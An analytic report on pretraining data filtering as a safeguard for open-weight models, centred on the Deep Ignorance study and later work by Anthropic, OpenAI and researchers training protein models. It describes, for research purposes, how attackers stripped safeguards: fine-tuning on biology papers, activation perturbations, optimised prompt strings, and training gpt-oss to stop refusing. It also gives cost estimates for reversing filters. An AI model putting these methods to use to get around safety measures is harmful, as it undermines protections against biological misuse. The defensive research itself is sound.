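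Filtering might also have removed texts containing multiple-choice questions, making the filtered models less familiar with the format. To check, the team trained the baseline and the weak-filter model further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two percentage points on the robust version, and the gap between them stayed the same. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

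### What the models knew before any tampering

The paper shows the results for circuit breaking only in charts, but the numbers are in the online documentation for the baseline model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. In the table below, lower scores are better in the two biology columns, where guessing scores about 25%. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

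| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Baseline with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| Baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |
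| Weak filter with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 56.5% |

On the cloze test, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance, and the weak filter came close. O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filtered models as near chance on WMDP-Bio, but that is harder to defend for the multiple-choice version, where the weak filter removed only half of the baseline's advantage over random guessing.

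The remaining lead could come from real knowledge or test-taking skill. The cloze results suggest test-taking skill, since knowledge should show up in both versions. The robust version also can't have removed every shortcut, because it drops a question only if all three models answered it correctly without reading it.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice test. With latent adversarial training added, it also matched the strong filter on the cloze test. One possible reason is that circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever it processes the forbidden subject, so tricks for guessing the answer stop working too. These results give developers little reason to choose filtering for a model that nobody can alter. The case for filtering depends on how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning, under which circuit breaking quickly fails.

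The strong filter removed almost twice as many annealing documents as the weak one but did slightly worse on the multiple-choice test. Chance alone can shift a score on the 868 questions by a point or two, so the two filters are best regarded as equally good on that test.

### Did filtering damage anything else?

The weak filter barely lowered the model's MMLU score, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 percentage points. The weak-filter model scored higher than the baseline on the general average, but this is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. Nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the model scored seven points higher. LAMBADA scores varied widely in this study, and the baseline's score fell by 16 points during annealing.

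O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering did no net harm to abilities outside biology. They tested harmless biology separately, using the high-school and college biology sections of MMLU, but left out the virology and medical genetics sections because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is a good reason to exclude them from a test of harmless knowledge, but a doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice the loss in those two subjects.

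The team was surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. It also trained a model with a lighter filter, which removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5. These made up 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. The model scored 38.0% on robust multiple choice and 29.4% on cloze. Averaged over the two tests, the lighter filter had nearly two-thirds of the weak filter's effect while removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents. A more accurate filter might achieve the rest of the effect without discarding harmless text such as basketball articles. Still, the lighter filter clearly left some of the unwanted knowledge in, which supports the team's preference for removing too much.

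### Adversarial prompts

The team also tried to draw biology knowledge out of the models with prompts alone, running each attack three times. One attack put 16 other questions with their correct answers before the test question. The other used a program and 32 practice questions to search for a string of characters that would push the model towards correct answers. This second attack needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which anyone with the weights can get.

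The filtered models resisted both attacks better than the baseline did. Compared with circuit breaking, they did better on average against the search program's strings but worse against the worked examples. They were especially resistant on cloze questions.

Once the team applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models withstood the worked examples too. The weak-filter model with circuit breaking had one of the lowest multiple-choice scores of any model in the study, at 25.5%, but it scored more than three points lower on MMLU than with the weak filter alone.

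### Teaching the model false biology

Training a model on false information might protect it more than only leaving facts out, because an attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill its gaps. Anthropic researchers had reported some success implanting false beliefs through made-up documents, and O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on a larger scale.

The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the WMDP-Bio papers in two ways. The first version swapped names, numbers and technical terms for wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In the example given to Claude, the anthrax bacterium grows in small, orange, square colonies. The second version was closer to nonsense and replaced the original science with references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data of models that had the strong filter.

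Training the models on false biology documents didn't work. The models seemed to learn the real biology slightly more slowly when attackers fine-tuned them, but this effect appeared only on multiple-choice questions. The false documents didn't improve resistance to the other attacks and sometimes weakened it. Training on them also often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores.

This is odd, since false statements shouldn't teach a model true ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better on the tests. They also think that Claude's errors didn't form a consistent false picture, because it rewrote each document separately and one might contradict another. No experiment supports either explanation, and a carefully planned set of falsehoods might work better.

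### The released models

EleutherAI published the project's unfiltered baseline model and 17 others with different filters, added defences or false documents. It also published snapshots taken during training for most of these models, so researchers can see when a model picks up a piece of knowledge. The unfiltered training data and the two stricter biology tests are also public. The team withheld its dataset of filtered pretraining text as a precaution.

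These are research models that few people would want to use for anything else. They work only in English, often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions, because they had no post-training beyond the added defences. They are mainly useful for comparison, since they give unlearning researchers a model built without the hazardous biology, which those researchers can rarely afford to train themselves. The models are also small enough to run on modest hardware.

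## How much retraining did the filtered models withstand?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject to test whether filtering outlasts circuit breaking. The filtered models regained some of the missing knowledge but scored below the unfiltered baseline even after 10,000 training steps, whereas circuit breaking failed early. Every defence in the study, alone or combined, failed when the testers both fine-tuned a model and put the relevant text in its prompt.

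### Fine-tuning on biology papers

In the main attack, the team trained each model on the stand-in papers that come with WMDP-Bio. The test's questions draw on the same papers, so this was like giving a student the textbook behind the exam. The papers yielded 80,000 training examples, and each model went through them twice, 16 at a time:

80,000 examples × 2 passes ÷ 16 examples per step = 10,000 steps

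The team ran the attack four times and averaged the results. Two runs updated every weight, and the other two used LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Mixing in Wikipedia text didn't make the attack stronger, so the team left it out. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. That is about 0.2% of the processor-hours it took to pretrain one of the models on slightly older hardware.

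Before fine-tuning, the filtered models scored 8 to 12 points below the unfiltered baseline on the two biology tests, and the circuit-broken model scored 7 to 13 points below it. The paper shows the scores after fine-tuning only as curves on a chart, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the outcome in a blog post. Every model's score rose. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after minor tampering, while the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the baseline at the end.

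The team counts filtering as tamper-resistant if a filtered model's WMDP-Bio score stays below the baseline's after tampering. This is a lenient standard, because the weak-filter model started about nine points below the baseline on each test and could regain eight of them and still pass. The team says it is aiming for resistance, not what it calls tamper-robustness. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an unlimited amount of good data, and it hopes that resistance is enough against attackers who have little such data.

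Stephen Casper, who led the attacks, went further in the University of Oxford's press release (2025), saying the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the filtered models' scores rose with further training, so they could learn some of the missing material. The test also measures harmless stand-in knowledge, so a low score is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

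### What "over an order of magnitude" compares

O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as existing post-training defences, but they don't give an exact ratio. They compare the 10,000 steps of their own attack with nine earlier papers in which attackers undid defences within several hundred steps or fewer. Their abstract puts the usual limit at a few dozen steps. Filtering lasted 20 times as long if earlier defences typically withstood 500 steps, and 200 times as long if they withstood 50.

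Steps are a rough measure of an attack's size, because earlier attackers often used more examples per step. The team lists the largest attacks in ten previous studies of hazardous biology. Two of these, the paper that introduced TAR and the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, used far fewer steps but much bigger batches. Each processed at most 64,000 examples (500 steps of 128 examples, and 1,000 steps of 64). The attack on the filtered models processed 160,000, only two and a half times as many as the biggest earlier attacks. This is consistent with the tenfold claim, which is based on when the defences failed, not when the attackers stopped.

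At about the same time, OpenAI researchers reported extensive fine-tuning attacks on the company's open-weight models. They didn't publish the number of steps or examples, so readers can't place those attacks on this scale.

The comparison within the study is more convincing than the one across studies. The circuit-broken model was the same baseline model with a defence added, and it was retrained on the same papers for the same number of passes. It failed early, unlike the filtered models. The team stopped at 10,000 steps, so the filtered models might have withstood more retraining, although their scores had been rising.

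### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The team repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

This is about the easiest kind of tampering for an attacker, since it takes no knowledge of biology and no special data. The result also suggests that an organisation could fine-tune a filtered model on its own documents without weakening the safeguard.

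One would expect this contrast if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that reached a similar view of post-training in general. It found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

### Changing the activations

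The filtered models did worst against attacks on their activations. These attacks leave the weights unchanged and use a program to search for a disturbance to the model's internal numbers that pushes it towards correct answers. The team searched for one disturbance that worked across 32 practice questions, then applied it to the rest of the test. They ran each attack three times.

The filtered models held up better than the circuit-broken ones on cloze questions. On multiple-choice questions, the team called the attack "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models, and the model with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training did better. This was the only tampering test in which filtering didn't do best.

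O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They didn't test this, but it is a reasonable explanation. A single disturbance found with 32 questions can't supply the answers to hundreds of others. It must either bring out knowledge the model already has or make the model better at guessing, and if it had brought out knowledge, the cloze scores should have risen too.

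Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the activation attacks than filtering alone did. It may also have made them slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, though O'Brien and colleagues don't claim this with any confidence.

### Giving the model the text

A model can help with a topic it wasn't trained on if someone pastes a relevant document into the prompt or connects the model to a search tool that finds one. Filtering the training data can't keep out information supplied this way, so the team tested how much the filtered models could do with it.

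The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the stand-in papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, and hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers also told Claude to avoid making the right answer the longest option, because that had given away answers in WMDP-Bio. Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions (closed book) and once with the matching abstract in the prompt (open book).

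The filtered model scored close to chance on closed-book questions and nearly matched the baseline on open-book questions, where it could read the relevant material. O'Brien and colleagues think the remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

Filtered models that also had circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the model whether the forbidden subject comes from the weights or the prompt. Filtering withstands fine-tuning, which undoes circuit breaking, but it fails when the model can retrieve the missing information. Circuit breaking still works in that case, so the two defences complement each other.

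However, every defence failed, including the combinations, when the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts. Fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, and the abstracts supply the information that filtering kept out of the training data. If an attacker already has the right document, a filtered model with circuit breaking probably withstands fine-tuning for little longer than an unfiltered model with circuit breaking.

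How much this matters depends on what the attacker uses the model for. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find hazardous text with a search tool can read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is fair for looking up a fact, but less persuasive for explaining a difficult paper, connecting it with others or working out why an experiment failed. In UK AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols, novices with AI models did much better than those with only the internet, though the study can't separate the effect of the models' own knowledge of biology from that of their ability to explain it.

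The open-book test can't settle this either. It favored the attacker because the abstract always contained the answer, leaving no irrelevant or misleading documents to sort through. The model also only had to pick one of four options using a short passage. A filtered model that can do this may still be unable to turn several papers into a usable plan, particularly at this size.

For models whose weights stay private, the same result could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a verified researcher is using it. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control what users connect to it.

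### Is 10,000 steps enough?

The team says that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are not very much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands. The extra steps take little computing time, as the 34 processor-hours show. If computing were the only obstacle, filtering would delay a competent attacker by less than a day.

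They argue instead that an attacker has to find text that teaches the missing subject, and that good text may be scarce. The experiments give this some support. Wikipedia articles restored nothing, however long the training went on, while the WMDP papers restored the most. The conference version of the paper adds a third kind of text, the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored as most likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filters had removed these documents, and the team used them to attack the baseline and the weak-filter model. After 150 million tokens, they had raised scores less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, and the difference was especially large on cloze questions.

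The team expects the difference to shrink if an attacker has all the text the filters removed, rather than a selection. The baseline learned its biology from this text, so someone who had all of it could in principle repeat what pretraining did. EleutherAI withheld the pretraining documents it filtered out, but most of the text came from the open web, so the difficulty lies in finding and sorting it.

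O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, because WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

The $200,000 is a weak basis for that estimate. It paid for test questions as well as training text, and an attacker doesn't need the questions. WMDP also covers cybersecurity, so only part of the money went to biology. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so nobody had to produce new ones. Once someone has assembled such a collection, others can copy it for free.

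Restoring dangerous knowledge could also take more effort in practice than it did in the tests. The WMDP papers are a fairly harmless substitute, chosen so that researchers could share them. Text that would help someone make a weapon is likely to be harder to find, and it takes an expert to tell whether it is correct and complete. This may be the best argument for filtering. A person who can judge which papers matter already has much of the expertise the model would provide, so the people most able to restore the knowledge need it least. The argument fails, though, if one such person restores a model and gives it to others.

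The $200,000 figure gives no indication of how much data an attacker needs. The team tested large quantities of expert-selected text but didn't measure how effective a smaller or less carefully chosen collection would be. They say the relation between the effort of building a hazardous dataset and the effect of training on it is not well understood. Until someone measures it, the number of steps a filtered model withstood can't be converted into the money or time an attack would take.

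### Why filtering may work for facts but not for behaviour

Two 2025 papers, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, had reported worse results from filtering training data for safety. Both groups removed toxic and other harmful text before training, but after safety training their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. They concluded that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

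That explanation doesn't fit the biology results or a smaller 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, who used distillation (training a student model to imitate another model) on filtered data. Their student models had up to 500 million weights, and the unwanted abilities were hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. A model can't work out the spike protein of a particular virus from general English if the few documents that describe it are missing. But a propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with any request, doesn't depend on particular facts. A model that has never read an insult still has the vocabulary to produce one, and a few examples in a prompt can show it what is wanted.

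The team tested this on two instruction-following models that Maini and colleagues had released, each with 1.7 billion weights. One was trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The team attacked both with example conversations, optimised prompt strings, changes to the activations, and 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on pairs of harmful requests and answers. GPT-4o then graded the models' replies to 250 new harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether the reply would work.

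Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and considerably easier to manipulate with example conversations. Circuit breaking worked well on the filtered models. The team also trained them on replies that complied with a harmful request but gave useless instructions. Like the false biology documents, this was largely ineffective.

These results are consistent with the conjecture but far from proving it. The two sets of models differ in size, training data, filter quality and whether they had any instruction training, and any of these differences could explain why filtering worked in one case and not the other. A proper test would train models of one kind from the same starting data, with facts filtered out for some and behaviour for others, and attack them all in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues present their account as speculation and warn against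 assuming that results from such small models apply to the largest ones.

If they are right, filtering suits only some of the dangers that the word "harmful" covers. It could keep specialist virology out of a model but not make the model unwilling to help. Many abilities fall between the two. Hacking, for example, depends partly on specific facts, such as known flaws in particular programs, but also on general programming, which no developer would filter out. The study doesn't test any such skills.

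### One size of model, one subject and one kind of test

The main experiments used only text models of one size, and even the baseline knew only a modest amount of the relevant biology. It scored 11 points above chance on the cloze test, so a filtered model that relearned everything the baseline knew would still have been a poor source of information. Larger models might relearn the material from fewer examples, or fill in missing facts from their general scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments at several sizes, which would let developers estimate how well filtering works as models become more capable.

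The filter's keywords, the attack's training text and the test questions all came from the same collection of papers. This makes the attack harder to withstand, because the attacker trains on the material that the questions cover. It also helps the defender, who knew in advance which knowledge would be tested. A real developer has to decide what counts as dangerous biology, but the team used WMDP-Bio's definition.

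Every biology score comes from four-option multiple-choice questions. None of the experiments tested whether a model could write a protocol, correct a mistake in one or plan a series of steps, so they can't show whether a partly restored model would be of practical use. The team acknowledges that the attacks set only a lower limit on what the models can be made to do. A different attack might recover more.

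## Has the filtering result held up?

Later studies support the claim that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but the evidence that the effect lasts is more mixed. Several teams have found that models trained without text on a subject learn less about it, and that the difference grows with model size, at least up to about five billion weights. In one study, however, the effect of filtering out whole documents lasted only slightly longer than that of unlearning, and two teams used few resources to restore abilities that filters had kept out of specialised biology models.

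### Does removing the text keep the knowledge out?

Anthropic ran the closest parallel experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data screened for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance:

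(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

That is less than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the weak filter removed at least half of the lead on both biology tests. But the Anthropic model's lead was small to begin with. Its 33.7% is well below the 46% that someone can score on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. Chen and colleagues also describe the model only as medium-sized, so readers can't tell how the result relates to other models.

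The Anthropic team found that a filter can do well on labelled examples and badly on real data. Its most accurate classifier, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on everything, so the team tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. The team suspects this happened because the labelled examples, which language models had written, differed too much from real documents.

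OpenAI's findings on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, seemed to contradict the positive results. The company screened the pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores and no such cut in its biology data. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology once they had trained away its refusals, but the two models scored about the same.

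Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, but the comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the data. A model trained on 50 passages about a virus may learn nearly as much as one trained on 100, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such passages. The two OpenAI models also came from different training runs, and other differences between them could have hidden a small effect.

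The most detailed evidence on model size comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. One of their filters discarded whole documents. Another worked on individual tokens, hiding the medical words and phrases and leaving the rest of the page. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

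slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because each improvement in prediction takes much more compute than the last. Still, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models' written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the baseline's, as graded by a language model.

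In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in a different kind of model. They also cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found it in language models with up to five billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

### How much retraining undoes a filter?

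Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with representation misdirection, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing the unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

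The document-filtering figure is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters also discarded whole documents and gave protection that lasted more than ten times as long as other defences. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missing medical text against discarding harmless text, so their filter probably let more medical text through. The studies also measured recovery differently. *Deep Ignorance* used answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford used how well the model predicted medical papers. Nobody can attribute the gap to either cause without running both filters on the same data.

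The least favourable results come from biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on viral sequences from a public database. They held back one species and trained on its close relatives. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 processor, the model predicted the missing species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they held back a whole genus, a broader group, 1,000 steps closed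 only part of the gap in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

The team also ranked mutations by predicted effect and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was close to that of a protein model trained without the filter. But Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they couldn't measure how much of the lost ability had returned.

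Maiwald and colleagues supplied that missing comparison. Their result is one of the most discouraging on filtering, and seven of the twelve authors work at UK AISI, which also helped produce the most encouraging one. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the omitted proteins. The filters barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. The table shows what it cost to make filtered models match unfiltered ones, converted from the team's compute figures at its assumed price of $4 per H100-hour. The sequence-prediction column covers the group of viral proteins for which restoring performance took the most compute.

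| Model size | Restoring sequence prediction | Restoring mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | $1.00–$1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million weights | $14–$15 | $2–$4 |
| 3 billion weights | $47–$79 | $16–$23 |

The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging for filtering, but even the highest cost is trivial. Performance on proteins from viruses that infect humans was also among the quickest to restore. The model with 650 million weights had caught up on these proteins by the first measurement, after at most about $2 of computing.

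These prices exclude the cost of finding the sequences, which is small because most are already in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues argue that hazardous text may be scarce, but this argument is weak when the missing material is a labelled public collection.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that anyone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. They interpret the reported 17 hours on two processors as covering all four fine-tuning runs, which puts one full run at about $50. This is a fair estimate of what the attack costs if the attacker already has the text, but it is too low for reversing the safeguard, because the filtered models still trailed the baseline when the attack ended. Nobody knows how much more training they would have needed, but an attacker could afford to spend many times the estimate.

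### OpenAI's attack on its own model

At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning to test how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, good data and strong tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers it should give more often. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact.

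For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of the training material was laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes that another model had inserted. The attacked model beat an expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, which the released version had refused to answer. It was still worse than experts at correcting protocols, and it scored below o3, a leading closed model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model.

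The cyber attack achieved much less. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model scored only slightly higher on harder ones, and it failed every simulated network without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither attacked version reached OpenAI's "High" danger level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

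This reassured OpenAI about one release in 2025, and UK AISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have since found far stronger cyber abilities in open-weight models. The attack is also weak evidence about filtering, because OpenAI had no unfiltered gpt-oss to compare against and so couldn't tell how much the filtering had reduced the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the filtered-out documents might have made it more dangerous.

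### Why the results differ

The breadth of the filter probably matters. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole fields of science builds more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics or general behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar contrast between broad domains and narrow behaviours. The Evo 2 experiments fit this, because the model learned much of what it needed about a missing species from close relatives and less from more distant viruses. Broader filters bring diminishing returns, though. In the protein models with 650 million weights, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the effect on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times.

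The same filter can appear to have a larger effect on a larger model. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A small model learns little about a specialised subject even from unfiltered data, so filtering makes little difference.

Post-training could also matter. The *Deep Ignorance* models had almost none, whereas gpt-oss had extensive reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to reason through problems and use tools may compensate for knowing less biology, although no study has isolated this effect. Post-training can also reintroduce the filtered knowledge if developers don't filter that data too.

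Finally, the tests measure different things. Predicting a viral protein's sequence, choosing an answer from four options and correcting a laboratory protocol require different amounts of memory and reasoning, so a filter could succeed on one test and fail on another. Casper and colleagues add that companies often don't document how much data they filtered, which makes precise comparison difficult.

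### Could a capable model work out what is missing?

Barez and colleagues object that a model might rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless science after unlearning, and the same objection applies to filtering. A filtered model might fail to recognise the name of a weapon but still solve the underlying problem if someone described it in ordinary scientific terms. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred facts from hints scattered through their training data.

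Anthropic's later experience gives the objection some support. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on the company's models. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he expected that effective filtering would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He gave no data. One *Deep Ignorance* co-author asked how thorough the filters were and whether Anthropic had replaced the missing documents with harmless biology, a step that had limited the damage in the earlier study.

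The published experiments mostly favour filtering at the model sizes tested. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families and did not readily compensate using the proteins they had seen. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on measured mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. An unfiltered model improved more from the same training, so the filter still had some effect.

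Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might master a subject from a few examples that the filter missed or that were included in the prompt. The scaling results therefore resolve the objection only for small models, not for the ones that worry governments most.

### Does a model with search tools need the knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues had already found that filtered models could use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. OpenAI's attack suggests this matters in practice. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores to removing its refusals and giving it a browser, neither of which requires putting the missing knowledge back into the weights.

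*Deep Ignorance* replied that people who can search for a document can read it themselves. Rathi and Radford argue instead that a model that lacks the knowledge has to look it up and reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect this. This helps only where a company runs the model on its own servers.

Developers could also train a filtered model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering on this training depends on the type of filter, although earlier work on toxic text had suggested that filtering would make it harder. After refusal training, models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the baseline, but did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering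 therefore works well with refusal training, but an attacker can still fine-tune the refusals away.

### Can developers separate hacking from programming?

Much hacking depends on general programming, which a filter can't remove without making the model far less useful. Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity as an open question for data filtering because offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined.

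The gpt-oss tests show why a lack of facts may not be the main obstacle. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw in hacking tasks had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses for ordinary users, and filtering hacking text out of the training data wouldn't stop the improvements from carrying over to hacking.

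A developer might still achieve partial separation by filtering out descriptions of particular attack techniques and keeping general programming. Rathi and Radford removed medicine with only a slight loss in biology, and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance* has said that biology also looked hard to separate before the team tried. But medicine has its own vocabulary and facts, while an attack may consist of ordinary programming steps put to a harmful purpose. Rathi and Radford consider filtering hard to get right when the concern is how people use an ability.

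### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that data filtering alone was not enough to make open-weight models safe. Attackers could fine-tune a model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and that his work had painted "a too rosy picture" of it. The paper had reported these weaknesses, but he thought it should have emphasised them more than what filtering could do.

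He also withdrew the paper's argument that a model adds little for someone who can already search for the information. He wrote that this had seemed reasonable in the summer of 2025, when he thought of AI mainly as chatbots. A year later, agents that ran his experiments around the clock were helping him enormously, even though he knew how to program. His experience shows that an AI system can still help someone who has access to the information. But he was using unfiltered models for software research, so his experience doesn't show how much a filtered model would help with laboratory biology.

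O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks a robust safeguard would stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it in context. He considers this a scientific problem that developers can't solve just by scaling up known techniques, and he urged them to invest in it immediately.

Some readers disagreed. One had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as robust. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models, so the concern was misplaced. The counterexample in the discussion was Moonshot, which says it filtered the data for a new Kimi model, but the second reader doubted that the released version would be as capable as the one Moonshot had demonstrated. Another commenter had become more optimistic about filtering.

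Researchers have begun to look for ways to make a filtered model harder to retrain. *DETER* (2026), a November paper on tamper resistance, uses filtering as its main comparison and examines whether developers can use the withheld text itself to make a model resist later fine-tuning on that subject. Roland and colleagues confine the hazardous knowledge during training to a small set of weights that a developer can delete before release. Unlike filtering, this produces two models from one training run, so a company could publish the version without the knowledge and keep the complete one for users it trusts.

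## What have the US centre and other national institutes contributed?

The American centre, CAISI, has published much less about durable safeguards than UK AISI. In January 2025 its predecessor listed data filtering and tamper-resistant training among the measures developers could take. CAISI has since evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. Its published findings cover the models' capabilities and, in some cases, how readily they help with harmful requests, but do not report any attempt to remove safeguards by retraining.

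The AI news page on NIST's website listed no study of durable safeguards as of 15 November 2026, and a news search on 4 December 2026 found none. Both checks would miss a paper that the US centre's staff had posted only in a research archive. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the lack of a public study is weak evidence of what its staff are working on.

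### Capability, compliance and durability

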